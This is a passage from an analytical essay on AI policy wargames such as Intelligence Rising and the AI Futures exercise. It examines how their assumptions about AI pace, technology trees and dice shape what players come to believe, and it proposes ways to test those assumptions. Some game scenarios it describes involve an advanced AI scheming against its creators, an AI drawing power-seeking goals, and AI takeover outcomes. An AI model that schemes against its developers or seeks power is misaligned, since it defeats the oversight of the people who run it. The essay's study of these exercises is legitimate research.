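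Omissions are the hardest assumptions to notice. A team that never reaches a dead end has no reason to wonder why, unless someone at the table remembers expert systems or another approach that failed. Real Life's *Model Citizens* gives an example from SimCity, a computer game about running a city. Critics have noted that the game leaves out race entirely, although race has shaped cities across North America. Players in the middle of a turn mostly don't have the time that critics have to compare a game with real cities.

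A facilitator's ruling is different because players know it comes from a person, and they can argue with it immediately. But they hear only the result and perhaps a reason. One session is also too short for them to notice if a facilitator is always slightly too generous to companies.

| Mechanic | What players see | What they may take it for | What they need in order to dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
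| Stated pace | The facilitator's announcement | The authors' central forecast | Their own view of timelines |
| Announced odds | The target on each die | A way to balance the game | Arithmetic that turns odds into years |
| Turn and action limits | The same limit for every team | Fairness, or a way to finish on time | A comparison with how quickly real governments and companies act |
| Technology tree | A chart of what comes next | A map of what researchers already expect | Knowledge of approaches that failed or aren't on the chart |
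| Separate safety rolls | Each team rolling its own dice | Fairness | The idea that several systems could share a flaw |
| Scripted events | News that everyone receives | Part of the setting | A sense of what would have to happen first |
| Facilitator's rulings | Results, sometimes with reasons | Expertise | Another facilitator's ruling on the same action |

### SimCity and its hidden assumptions

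SimCity sold two million copies in the five years after its release in 1989, and critics soon asked what people were learning from it about cities. In The American Prospect (1994), the sociologist Paul Starr described playing it with his eleven-year-old daughter. When he complained that the program was biased against neighbourhoods that mix homes with businesses, she told him, "It's just the way the game works."

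Starr had heard almost the same answer at the White House, where he worked on President Clinton's health plan. When he criticised an assumption in a model that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what legislation will cost, was likely to use, a colleague told him not to waste his breath. His doubts made no difference because the plan still had to satisfy the model. He adds that many people consciously distrust official projections, yet the projections have immense influence in practice. An official who doubts the pace of AI progress in a game could end up in the same position if their department has no other analysis.

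Some of SimCity's assumptions are hidden numbers. According to Starr, a city in the game sells 70% of its industrial output elsewhere, while its residents consume 70% of its commercial output. A new city has few residents, so it has to begin with industry. Players learn to build factories first without seeing either percentage. The game's designer, Will Wright, also exaggerated the effects of players' decisions, because many real decisions have effects too small to notice.

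Starr wasn't very worried about SimCity itself because its numbers were so obviously fictional. He would have been more worried about a game that used real data. AI games are less obviously fictional. Their players run Alphabet or the Chinese government in a story that starts in a named year, and a date such as April 2027 looks much more like a prediction than a tax rate in an invented city does.

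A related game, SimHealth, let players change some of its assumptions and choose their own values, but more liberty always meant less equality. Starr objects that the two often reinforce each other. For example, national health insurance covers everyone equally and also leaves people free to change jobs without losing coverage. Players who agreed with Starr couldn't remove the trade-off. An AI game with adjustable odds could similarly mislead players into feeling that they had set the forecast themselves, when the tree and the turn limit still determine most of it.

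Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, took up Starr's argument in The American Prospect in 1997. She had interviewed Marcia, a tenth-grader who was good at SimCity and had a list of its ten most useful rules. The sixth was "Raising taxes always leads to riots." Turkle thought Marcia could not tell this rule of the game from a rule about real cities, or ask how someone might write the game so that higher taxes led to social harmony.

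Turkle describes three responses to simulations. "Simulation resignation" means accepting a simulation on its own terms. Thirteen-year-old Tim did this when he played SimLife, a game about ecosystems, without knowing what an "orgot" was, even though the game kept displaying updates about his. "Simulation denial" means rejecting simulations as far as possible, as some physicists at MIT did. Turkle wanted a third response, a new kind of criticism in which people examine a simulation's built-in assumptions much as readers ask who wrote a text and why.

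Players of an AI game need some resignation, since a session would never finish if they disputed every rule. Resignation becomes a problem only if it lasts after the game ends. Denial also has a drawback, because someone who dismisses the AI Futures exercise for its seemingly absurd pace will miss what it could teach about negotiating under pressure.

Marcia's story is weaker evidence than it appears. She presented her list as rules "of Sim", and Turkle doesn't report asking her whether real tax rises lead to riots. Marcia may have known that they usually don't. The interview shows that a player can master a rule without asking why it is there, but it doesn't show whether she believed the rule held outside the game.

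Wright was more optimistic about players. He told Starr that playing SimCity is a process of discovering how the model works. In a 2001 interview quoted by Real Life, he said that players spend much of their time trying to "reverse engineer the simulation". This is plausible for SimCity, because a player can raise taxes in dozens of cities and watch what happens, but most players of an AI game play only one session.

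Suppose a facilitator keeps the odds secret, and a team wants to know whether its chance of a breakthrough each turn is 70% or 50%. In the sample game, reaching the top level takes an average of 11.4 years at 70% and 16 years at 50%. The team has a 74% chance of succeeding at least four times in six attempts if the odds are 70%, and a 34% chance if they are 50%. A team that does this well has some evidence for the higher figure, but it would need many more sessions to be confident.

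Real Life argues that SimCity also makes modelling itself seem natural. A player might doubt every number in the game and still come away thinking that a model can capture how a city works. Similarly, a player of an AI game might dispute the odds, the dates and the safety roll but never question whether AI progress consists of levels.

### Does showing players the model help?

If players miss assumptions because they can't see them, designers could show players the model. Researchers have tested this with business simulators, computer games in which players run a company. A simulator is "transparent" if players can look up the causal links behind their results, such as how a change in price affects sales.

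Größler's *Structural Transparency as an Element of Business Simulators* reports an experiment with 34 graduate students. Twelve heard a 45-minute lecture, with exercises, about the feedback links in the game's model, and could also open help pages that explained its structure. Ten had the same help pages but heard a lecture on business ratios that was useless for the game. The other twelve heard the same business ratios lecture and had only ordinary help pages. Everyone took a knowledge test, played three 15-turn scenarios, and then took another test.

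The students who heard the lecture about the model improved clearly between the two tests, while the other groups did not. The lecture group also scored highest in the game, but its lead over the group with ordinary help was statistically significant only in the last scenario, where the company was close to bankruptcy. The structural help pages did little by themselves, probably because students rarely used them, opening a page only about 11 to 13 times on average over 45 turns. When Größler combined the two groups that had structural help, they played no better than the group without it.

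The lecture's apparent benefit is uncertain. The groups were small, and students chose their own group without knowing how the groups differed. The group with ordinary help scored highest on both knowledge tests, so the lecture group may partly have been catching up. Größler also concedes that it was a mistake to leave out a group that heard the lecture but had no structural help pages. Größler, Maier and Milling (2000) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Enhancing Learning Capabilities by Providing Transparency in Business Simulators* and conclude that the subject needs further research.

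A later experiment also found limited benefits. *Providing structural transparency when exploring a model's behavior* describes people managing a small developing nation in an online simulation. All of them could explore the model beforehand, but only half explored it through a diagram linking its structure to its behaviour. *Effects of structural transparency in system dynamics simulators on performance and understanding* (2015), which seems to report the results, found that the two groups performed equally well. Together with earlier studies, this suggested that exploring a model first improves performance and understanding, and that diagrams add less.

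These results give some reason to doubt that players will notice an assumption just because it is in the rulebook. Größler's students were urged to use the help pages and mostly didn't. Players in a four-hour negotiation have even less time to read.

But the experiments tested whether students understood the model, and players of an AI game also have to say where the model could be wrong. Größler asked, for example, whether a lower price would raise revenue in a given situation, and the right answer depended on how the simulated company worked. A student could get full marks without doubting that real companies work that way. Marcia would probably have done very well on such a test about SimCity. Teaching the model better doesn't necessarily help players see where it could be wrong.

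### What a debrief can correct

The debrief is the organisers' main chance to distinguish the game's model from the real world. In the debrief for the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising, players learned the hidden information, assessed how well they had met their roles' goals and discussed which developments had surprised them.

Avin and colleagues value this discussion because it challenges the facilitator's biases and helps participants internalise what they have learned. These aims can conflict. If a player has learned that transformative AI arrives within 12 years, a discussion that reinforces the lesson also reinforces the designers' choice of pace.

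The designers stress the fast timeline in every debrief, so by the end players should at least recognise it as an assumption. But the warning gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, so players have to guess how much to adjust for it.

A player can also correct the dates but keep conclusions that depended on other rules. Someone might stretch the 12 years to 30 and think this corrects for the fast pace. But governments in the game still had only two actions for every round of research, so the player is left with the impression that they can't keep up. The designers describe warning players about the timeline, but not about the missing dead ends or the separate safety rolls. Hearing them admit one bias could even make players trust the other rules more.

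People who only hear about the results don't get a debrief. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. Its article reports that a race usually develops between companies but doesn't mention that the designers sped up AI progress or gave companies a default head start. A reader could reasonably take the race as a finding independent of those design choices.

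Neither of the designers' two papers compares players who heard the warning with players who didn't. Giving the warning is better than saying nothing, but it may do little to change what players believe a month later.

### What players believed afterwards

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, playing the game made it normal to talk about transformative AI, including topics that people might find too speculative or controversial to raise at work. Players can become more willing to discuss transformative AI without thinking it any more likely. A civil servant who still gives RTAI a 5% chance by 2035 may become willing to plan for it, which could be the most useful effect of the session.

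The facilitators also think the technology tree gave players a more nuanced understanding of AI progress. Players may have learned general lessons, such as that AI research builds on earlier results and that computing power and cybersecurity matter more than they had realised. But they may also have learned the tree's particular order of technologies. Someone who played in 2021 and remembered language and reinforcement learning as separate lanes would have had to unlearn this when companies combined them.

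Participants generally arrived fairly confident about the future of AI and came to appreciate how uncertain it is. This suggests they didn't simply absorb a forecast, since that should have made them more confident. However, the game's uncertainty is mostly about who will reach RTAI, on which turn, and whether it will be safe. The tree always leads to RTAI, so a player could become less certain about those questions and more certain that someone will build it.

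Players' concerns also changed during a session. In the first turns, they tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games before ChatGPT's release. Later they usually turned to catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a sign that the game broadens players' perspectives. But the most dangerous systems are at the end of the tree, so players would have to worry about them in the last turns even if the game didn't change their views.

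Players did resist one idea, that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this resistance may reflect a realistic view of markets. They also suggest that players had trouble imagining extreme outcomes, and compare the scenario to the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s. They discuss the resistance under the heading of common misconceptions, which shows how a player who notices an assumption can look like one who has failed to learn. The precedent is useful, but a sceptic could reply that the East India Company relied on a royal charter and lost its power to the British state.

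That idea was easier to challenge than most because it contradicted what players knew about business and came up as an event in the story. The facilitators don't report similar resistance to the shared tree or the separate safety rolls. Players may have accepted those rules, or the facilitators may not have recorded their objections.

The participant who doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the AI Futures exercise took all three steps: they noticed how much persuasion had mattered in the game, recognised that this was uncertain, and lowered their confidence in the lesson. They still thought it might be wise for developers to prevent AI systems from unduly influencing their users, because highly persuasive systems remained quite possible. This is one account by someone who had played at least twice, so it doesn't show how a typical first-time player would respond.

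The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who know its rules best, have also changed their views. They became much more worried about a military conflict over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. And they learned to respect the role of arbitrary factors, which the game represents with dice.

Some of this may be real insight into how people act under pressure. But the designers made RTAI a way to win, which gives the team in second place a reason to attack, and they decided how much would depend on dice. Knowing that they invented these rules doesn't make it easy for them to discount the rules' effects on what they saw in 43 vivid games. A player who knows the rules much less well will probably find it even harder.

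### Learning something or absorbing a forecast

A player who finishes a game expecting RTAI much sooner than before may have learned something about AI or may have absorbed the designers' choice of pace. Avin and colleagues cite a 1974 study which found that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own but accepted equally surprising events as history. By the fourth turn of a game, players have lived through its forecast, which makes it a kind of history for them. This can help them take an unfamiliar possibility seriously, but it can also lead them to accept a doubtful forecast they would usually object to.

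The arrival of RTAI in a game gives players hardly any evidence about when it will arrive in reality. Suppose a player thinks RTAI has a 10% chance of arriving within 12 years, then plays a game in which it does. If the designers would have chosen the same pace whatever they believed about real AI progress, the player's estimate should still be 10%.

Perhaps the designers' expertise makes their choice slightly informative. Suppose they would choose a fast pace 80% of the time if RTAI were going to arrive within 12 years, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because fast games are also more dramatic. The player should then move from 10% to 13%. To justify a move to 60%, the designers would have to be 13.5 times as likely to choose a fast pace if RTAI were that close as they would be if it weren't.

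A larger change in a player's timeline can still be reasonable if the player learns an argument during the game. Someone who had never considered that AI could speed up AI research might revise their timeline substantially after thinking about it. They can check that argument against evidence from outside the game, which they can't do with a date that came from a lucky roll.

Role-play may also teach players about how people make decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices were both very bad at predicting what people in a conflict would do, even when asked to put themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the conflict together made decisions much closer to the real ones. This research supports changing one's mind about how governments might respond to an AI race, but not about how fast AI will improve or how hard alignment is, because players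 don't decide those things.

Varying the pace of the game would help separate the explanations. Suppose two similar groups both start with a median forecast of 2050 for RTAI. One plays a version in which RTAI arrives after about 12 years, and the other plays one in which it takes about 30. If the first group's median moves to 2040 and the second's stays at 2050, players are probably absorbing the pace. If both move to 2045, the cause is probably something the versions share, which could be a good argument or another assumption, such as a technology tree that always leads to RTAI.

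Players' reasons would help to distinguish these. A player who says "governments had no time to respond" is describing the game, while one who mentions the growth of computing power can point to evidence outside it. Interviewers could also ask separately how likely fast progress is and what would happen if it occurred. A player who changes only the second answer has used the game in a way that fits its designers' stated premise.

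It would also be useful to compare the answers of players in different roles. Avin and colleagues mention an experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Everyone in a session of Intelligence Rising sees the same progress, so if players who ran Alphabet leave with much shorter timelines than those who ran the American government, their roles have probably affected their judgement.

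The available evidence can't settle any of this. It consists of the impressions of facilitators who wanted the game to change people's expectations. Participants may also have been too polite to say they found the premise silly. The facilitators' separate study, which uses surveys and interviews, suits the question better. But a survey that only collected players' timelines before and after play would show how much they changed, but not why.

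### Do experts notice more?

Many players of Intelligence Rising know the field well. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. Experts are better able to notice questionable rules. An AI researcher can name an approach that the tree leaves out, and someone who works with chip manufacturers will know whether a new factory could open within one turn.

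Which assumptions experts notice probably depends on their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people with technical backgrounds often focused on capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A civil servant may therefore object to getting two actions per turn but accept the research dice, and an engineer may do the opposite.

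Experts can also share the designers' assumptions. Someone who already expects RTAI by 2035 has no reason to question a game in which it arrives in 2034. Groups mostly heard about Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, so players tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

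Players' knowledge of AI risk increased over the four years of games, and the facilitators say that this focused sessions on the harder aspects of races and coordination. Better-informed players thus seem to have gone deeper into the questions the game was designed to raise. This made the discussions better, but players could do it without asking whether those were the right questions.

A mixed group has a better chance of catching an assumption than an equally expert group with one outlook. Suppose each of ten players has a 10% chance of noticing that the technology tree has no dead ends. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is 65%. If they all learned about AI from the same people and would all notice or all miss it, the chance is 10%.

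## How can designers expose and test the assumptions?

Designers can tell players what the game leaves out, which makes them more likely to notice, for example, that its technology tree has no dead ends. Designers can also calculate what their rules imply before anyone plays, run the same game under different conditions, or hide the pace of AI from the players. Each approach takes time and catches only some assumptions.

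### Publishing the rules

People who can read a game's rules can look for its assumptions without having to play at the same time. RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020), a strategy game about defence policy, is a precedent from outside AI. Players outline a strategy and then try to carry it out with limited forces and resources. RAND sells the game, so anyone who thinks it gives a country the wrong forces can buy a copy and dispute the details.

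The makers of AI games have mostly published less. Contrary Research has a public rules page, and anyone with Civilization V can study CSER's modification by playing it repeatedly. Intelligence Rising's designers have described its main mechanics, but not how many successes a technology needs. In early 2026, a commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* guessed that the rules of the AI Futures exercise were ready to publish and asked to see them. As of October 2026, the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have released them.

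Designers may have good reasons to withhold rules. Players who know the odds can plan around them, and a group that sells workshops may not want to release its game for free. About half of the 43 Intelligence Rising games were paid workshops. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also want other teams to develop and run games about AI so that teams can compare lessons, and publishing the full rules would make that much easier.

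A one-page sheet listing each important parameter, its source and who disputes it would be more useful than a rulebook alone, since the students in Größler's experiment rarely opened the help pages that explained their simulator. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), which the research organisation CNA developed with the US Naval War College, offers a similar format. For each element of a military wargame, it gives the function, the ways it can fail and questions for the designer. CNA says the method requires no new design procedures.

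Part of a sheet for Intelligence Rising could look like this:

| Parameter | Designers' reason | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| RTAI within about 12 years | Fast progress keeps the politics familiar | People who expect RTAI much later |
| Two policy actions per team each turn | Teams have to decide what they care about most | People who think governments can do more in a crisis |
| Four levels, with RTAI at the top | The designers' best guess in 2019 and 2020 | People who expect progress to stall before RTAI |
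| New chips from Arizona in 2026 or 2027 | Not stated | The designers themselves, who later expected 2028 |

Contrary Research's rules page shows what a sheet could add. On that page, players read that an intelligence explosion begins in late 2027, with AI making "a year's progress every week". Taken literally, that is a progress multiplier of 52, about twice what Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for a superhuman AI researcher. Players also read that the most advanced AI is scheming against its creators, so the game settles whether that AI is aligned before they make a decision. Designers could use a sheet to point out that these events closely resemble *AI 2027* and that Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect nothing like them.

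Designers can list only assumptions they know they made. The designers of Intelligence Rising might not think to include the lack of dead ends, so they should ask someone who disagrees with them to help write the sheet. They also can't list rulings a facilitator hasn't made yet, but facilitators could write down when they expect RTAI and how hard they think alignment is, then share their answers in the debrief.

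Records of sessions are useful too. The Hoover Institution at Stanford is building an open archive of wargames and their data. It argues that wargames can't predict the outcome of a crisis but can help explain how one came about, and that researchers need to look for patterns across many games. Intelligence Rising's facilitators are asked to note any changes to the format, such as an extra round, on a documentation form, but they didn't complete it for most games.

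### Calculating the results before play

In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Elizabeth Bartels of RAND advises people who commission wargames that a game is not the best approach if the answer they want is a number. A designer who wants to know the average date at which a set of dice rules produces advanced AI, for example, can calculate it without inviting any players.

The sample game has four levels, and a team can advance at most one level per turn. If a team has three dice, the designer can change the result that counts as a success on each die and the length of a turn.

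| Success on each die | Chance of a level each turn | Average time, two-year turns | Average time, one-year turns | Average time, six-month turns | Chance of reaching the top in six turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 42% | 19 years | 9.5 years | 4.7 years | 21% |
| 5 or 6 | 70% | 11.4 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years | 75% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 88% | 9.1 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years | 97% |

Changing the dice target from the hardest to the easiest roughly halves the time to advanced AI, while shortening each turn from two years to six months divides it by four. A designer who wants the game to match a particular forecast should therefore consider turn length before the dice, though the dice are likely to get more attention.

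The last column suggests why. The chance of reaching the top in six turns depends on the dice, not on how many years a turn represents. If a test group keeps running out of time before anyone builds advanced AI, the designer will notice and make the rolls easier. A turn that represents four times too many years causes no such problem, because the group still makes the same number of decisions and finishes at the same time. Playtesting can therefore produce an enjoyable game without revealing that its dates are wrong.

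A designer can also calculate how much difference the players could make. If a team recruits one more researcher every turn, it rolls three dice on the first turn, four on the second and so on. With two-year turns and success on a 5 or 6, even this successful recruitment only reduces the average time to the top from 11.4 years to 9.5. Relabelling each turn as six months, without the extra recruits, reduces it by more than eight years. A player would therefore be wrong to conclude from this game that recruitment determines when advanced AI arrives.

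These calculations take minutes for the sample game. A real game takes longer to analyse because teams can poach researchers, publish results and attack each other, but a simple computer program could still play thousands of games with different strategies. The main difficulty is deciding how the simulated teams should behave. Simulated teams also can't invent an unexpected treaty, and the program would need a rule for every judgement that a facilitator normally makes.

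Calculations and games can check each other. War on the Rocks describes a RAND project that modelled how a conflict in space could escalate. Before taking on the cost of building a program to examine thousands of cases, the team wanted to make sure the model was accurate. A game can help by showing whether people consider options that the model leaves out.

Language models could replace the simulated teams and play the whole game hundreds of times. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* questions whether 50 AI agents would be a good substitute for people, because the game is supposed to show how less-than-rational players respond to incentives and emotions. This matters less for testing the research rules, since a designer mostly needs to know whether any reasonable strategy changes the date by much. Findings from these simulations about how governments behave would be harder to trust.

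### Running the same game under different conditions

Organisers can calculate that a different pace would give governments twice as many turns, but to learn what players would do with those turns, they have to run the game more than once and change something between runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four types of policy game that Bartels set out in 2020. In one, the "alternative conditions" game, organisers compare decisions made in different environments to see how the conditions affect them. The other three are used to gather experts' views of a problem, look for new options, or judge players' actions against a standard.

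Two sessions of the AI Futures exercise come close to an alternative conditions game. In one, which was similar to "Plan A", a worried American government led a pause and the humans won. In the other, "Optimal China", China had that role and the AIs won. The other players, including the AI companies and Europe, mostly acted as they expected their real counterparts to act.

The participant who played both thought China was too weak to stop the race. Even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't support China's proposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States. Even if China put all its resources into catching up on compute and led on safety, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about an AI takeover.

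This explanation is plausible, but more than the government's identity changed between the two sessions. The AI player draws new goals each time, and in Optimal China it drew goals that made the AI want power. The two governments also had different aims. China found American dominance as unacceptable as an AI takeover, so it had to prevent both, while the American government in Plan A could fall back on winning the race. The people playing China may also have affected the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought they could have played more aggressively.

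Chance could also explain the results. If humans won half of all sessions whichever government was worried about AI, two sessions would still end differently half the time. The comparison is more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing one. For example, a worried government may need most of the world's computing power to stop a race. Organisers could test this by running Optimal China again with the chips divided equally and the AI's goals unchanged.

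A convincing test would need many sessions, even if the effect were large. Suppose humans win 50% of sessions at a fast pace and 80% at a slow one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, organisers would need about 39 sessions at each pace, or 78 in total. Intelligence Rising's 43 games took nearly 200 hours, so at that rate 78 would take about 360.

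In published accounts, organisers vary the actors more than the pace of technology. Avin and colleagues tried many combinations of governments, companies, campaigners and international bodies in their free-form games. Later versions of Intelligence Rising sometimes replaced Alphabet or Tencent with Microsoft or Baidu, but the core rules stayed largely the same. The Endgame dropped the European Union after the people playing that role found little to do. The Montréal group moved the start of the AI Futures exercise from 2027 to 2028 but kept the acceleration that follows. The free-form games did use turns of either one or two years, but Avin and colleagues don't compare the results.

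Changing an actor is easier than slowing AI progress, because the organisers only have to write a new role, whereas a slower pace may require them to rewrite the events, the technologies and the expected ending. Many of these groups are also more interested in learning about governments and companies than about the effects of a slower takeoff. But if they always use the same pace, they can't tell which of their findings about governments depend on that pace.

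Decision games, which are much shorter, would make the comparison practical. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they also work online with little loss of data quality. Organisers could give half the participants a scenario in which superintelligence is nine months away and the other half one in which it is five years away, then ask each person what the president should do. If everyone answered privately before any discussion, collecting 78 separate answers would take six 13-person sessions instead of 78. The answers would show how the deadline affects advice, though not how rivals would react to it over several turns.

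### Drawing the world at random

Organisers can also vary the pace of AI progress without telling players which version they are playing. Before the session, the facilitator draws one card each for timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and keeps them secret until the debrief. The AI Futures exercise already draws the AI's goals at random, but players know in advance how fast AI will progress if they don't stop it.

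In the sample game, the timelines card could set the target on the research dice. The takeoff card could determine whether each level adds one die or doubles the team's dice, and the alignment card could set the chance that advanced systems are safe. The facilitator would roll behind a screen and announce only whether a team had succeeded.

Players would then have to judge the pace from what happened. Suppose the three targets in the table are equally likely, and a team with three dice completes a level on its first turn. The chance that it is in the fastest world rises from 33% to 44%. After a second success in a row, four years into the story, the chance is 53%, which still leaves a 47% chance that the team is in one of the slower worlds. A government that waits until it is sure will probably act too late, but if it acts at once, it may use its actions on a crisis that is still decades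 away.

Hiding the pace of AI progress gives players a reason to look for policies that work at several speeds and to give up actions for better information, whereas players who know the pace can plan for the announced date. The officials in RAND's exercises asked for a government that could assess advanced AI quickly. In this game, a team could use an action to make such an assessment, learn something about one of the cards, and find out in the debrief whether it had helped.

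A random draw also changes how designers write a scenario. In a 1974 article that Avin and colleagues cite, H. A. DeWeerd of RAND argued that designers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards to make it plausible. He preferred to establish the context first and then look for likely events. A facilitator who draws the cards first has to work in a similar order, and some draws won't produce a crisis.

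The choice of cards is still an assumption. A deck with dates of 2030, 2035 and 2045 leaves out anyone who expects RTAI in 2070 or never, and players may take the earliest and latest cards as the limits of informed opinion. Drawing the takeoff and alignment cards separately also assumes that the two are independent. If a third of the takeoff cards are fast and a third of the alignment cards are hard, a fast takeoff and hard alignment come up together in 11% of games. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff makes alignment hard, because researchers have less time to study each system, could put the figure as high as 33%.

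One remedy is to ask players for their own forecasts before the session, then draw one of them. Players would find it harder to dismiss a date that someone at the table believes, and a sceptical group would get a slower game than one made up of people who work on AI risk. However, a group whose members all agree would only play out what they already believe.

### Why designers may prefer one severe case

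Random draws conflict with the need to fit an interesting story into an afternoon. If designers think there is a 10% chance of RTAI within 12 years and build the deck accordingly, RTAI will be missing from nine sessions out of ten. A client who commissions ten sessions has a 35% chance of never seeing it. Designers could add more fast cards to the deck and tell players so, but they would again be choosing a pace partly for drama.

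Players' attention is limited as well. CSER reports that later versions of Intelligence Rising simplified technology development, partly to keep the game focused on its main objectives. Hidden cards and assessment actions would add back some of that complexity. If the purpose is to practise an emergency meeting, as in RAND's exercises, the scenario has to include an emergency. A group that rehearses one severe case carefully may also learn more than a group that rushes through three.

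These are good arguments for a training exercise but weaker ones for research. Selway (2025) separates games that teach a subject or a skill from analytical games, which are used to answer specific questions or compare variations. Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargames. A teacher can choose one pace and explain the choice afterwards, but a researcher who concludes that governments are too slow for AI needs to know whether they would still look slow at another pace.

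Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily educational, but they also draw recommendations from it, including that governments should explore nationalising AI companies early. The more a government relies on such recommendations, the stronger the case for testing them under different game rules.

As a compromise, groups that can play only once could play the severe case as written, then spend the last 15 minutes of the debrief discussing which decisions they would change if AI had taken three times as long. This would help them separate policies they would have chosen anyway, such as securing data centres against theft, from those that depended on the pace, such as nationalising a company only because they had one turn left. The answers would be guesses, but the facilitator wouldn't have to change any rules.

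Avin and colleagues were exploring a less dramatic game in 2020, but neither the 2025 paper nor CSER's page describes a finished version. They may have lost some of their motivation for it when real AI progress turned out closer to their fast version than they had expected.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues still see a use for narrower games if AI progress stagnates, because they expect existing systems to take a long time to affect the whole economy. They compare this to the spreadsheet, which took decades of engineering to become the tool people use today. In a game based on that comparison, AI could stay at level three for the whole session while companies and governments worked out what to do with it.
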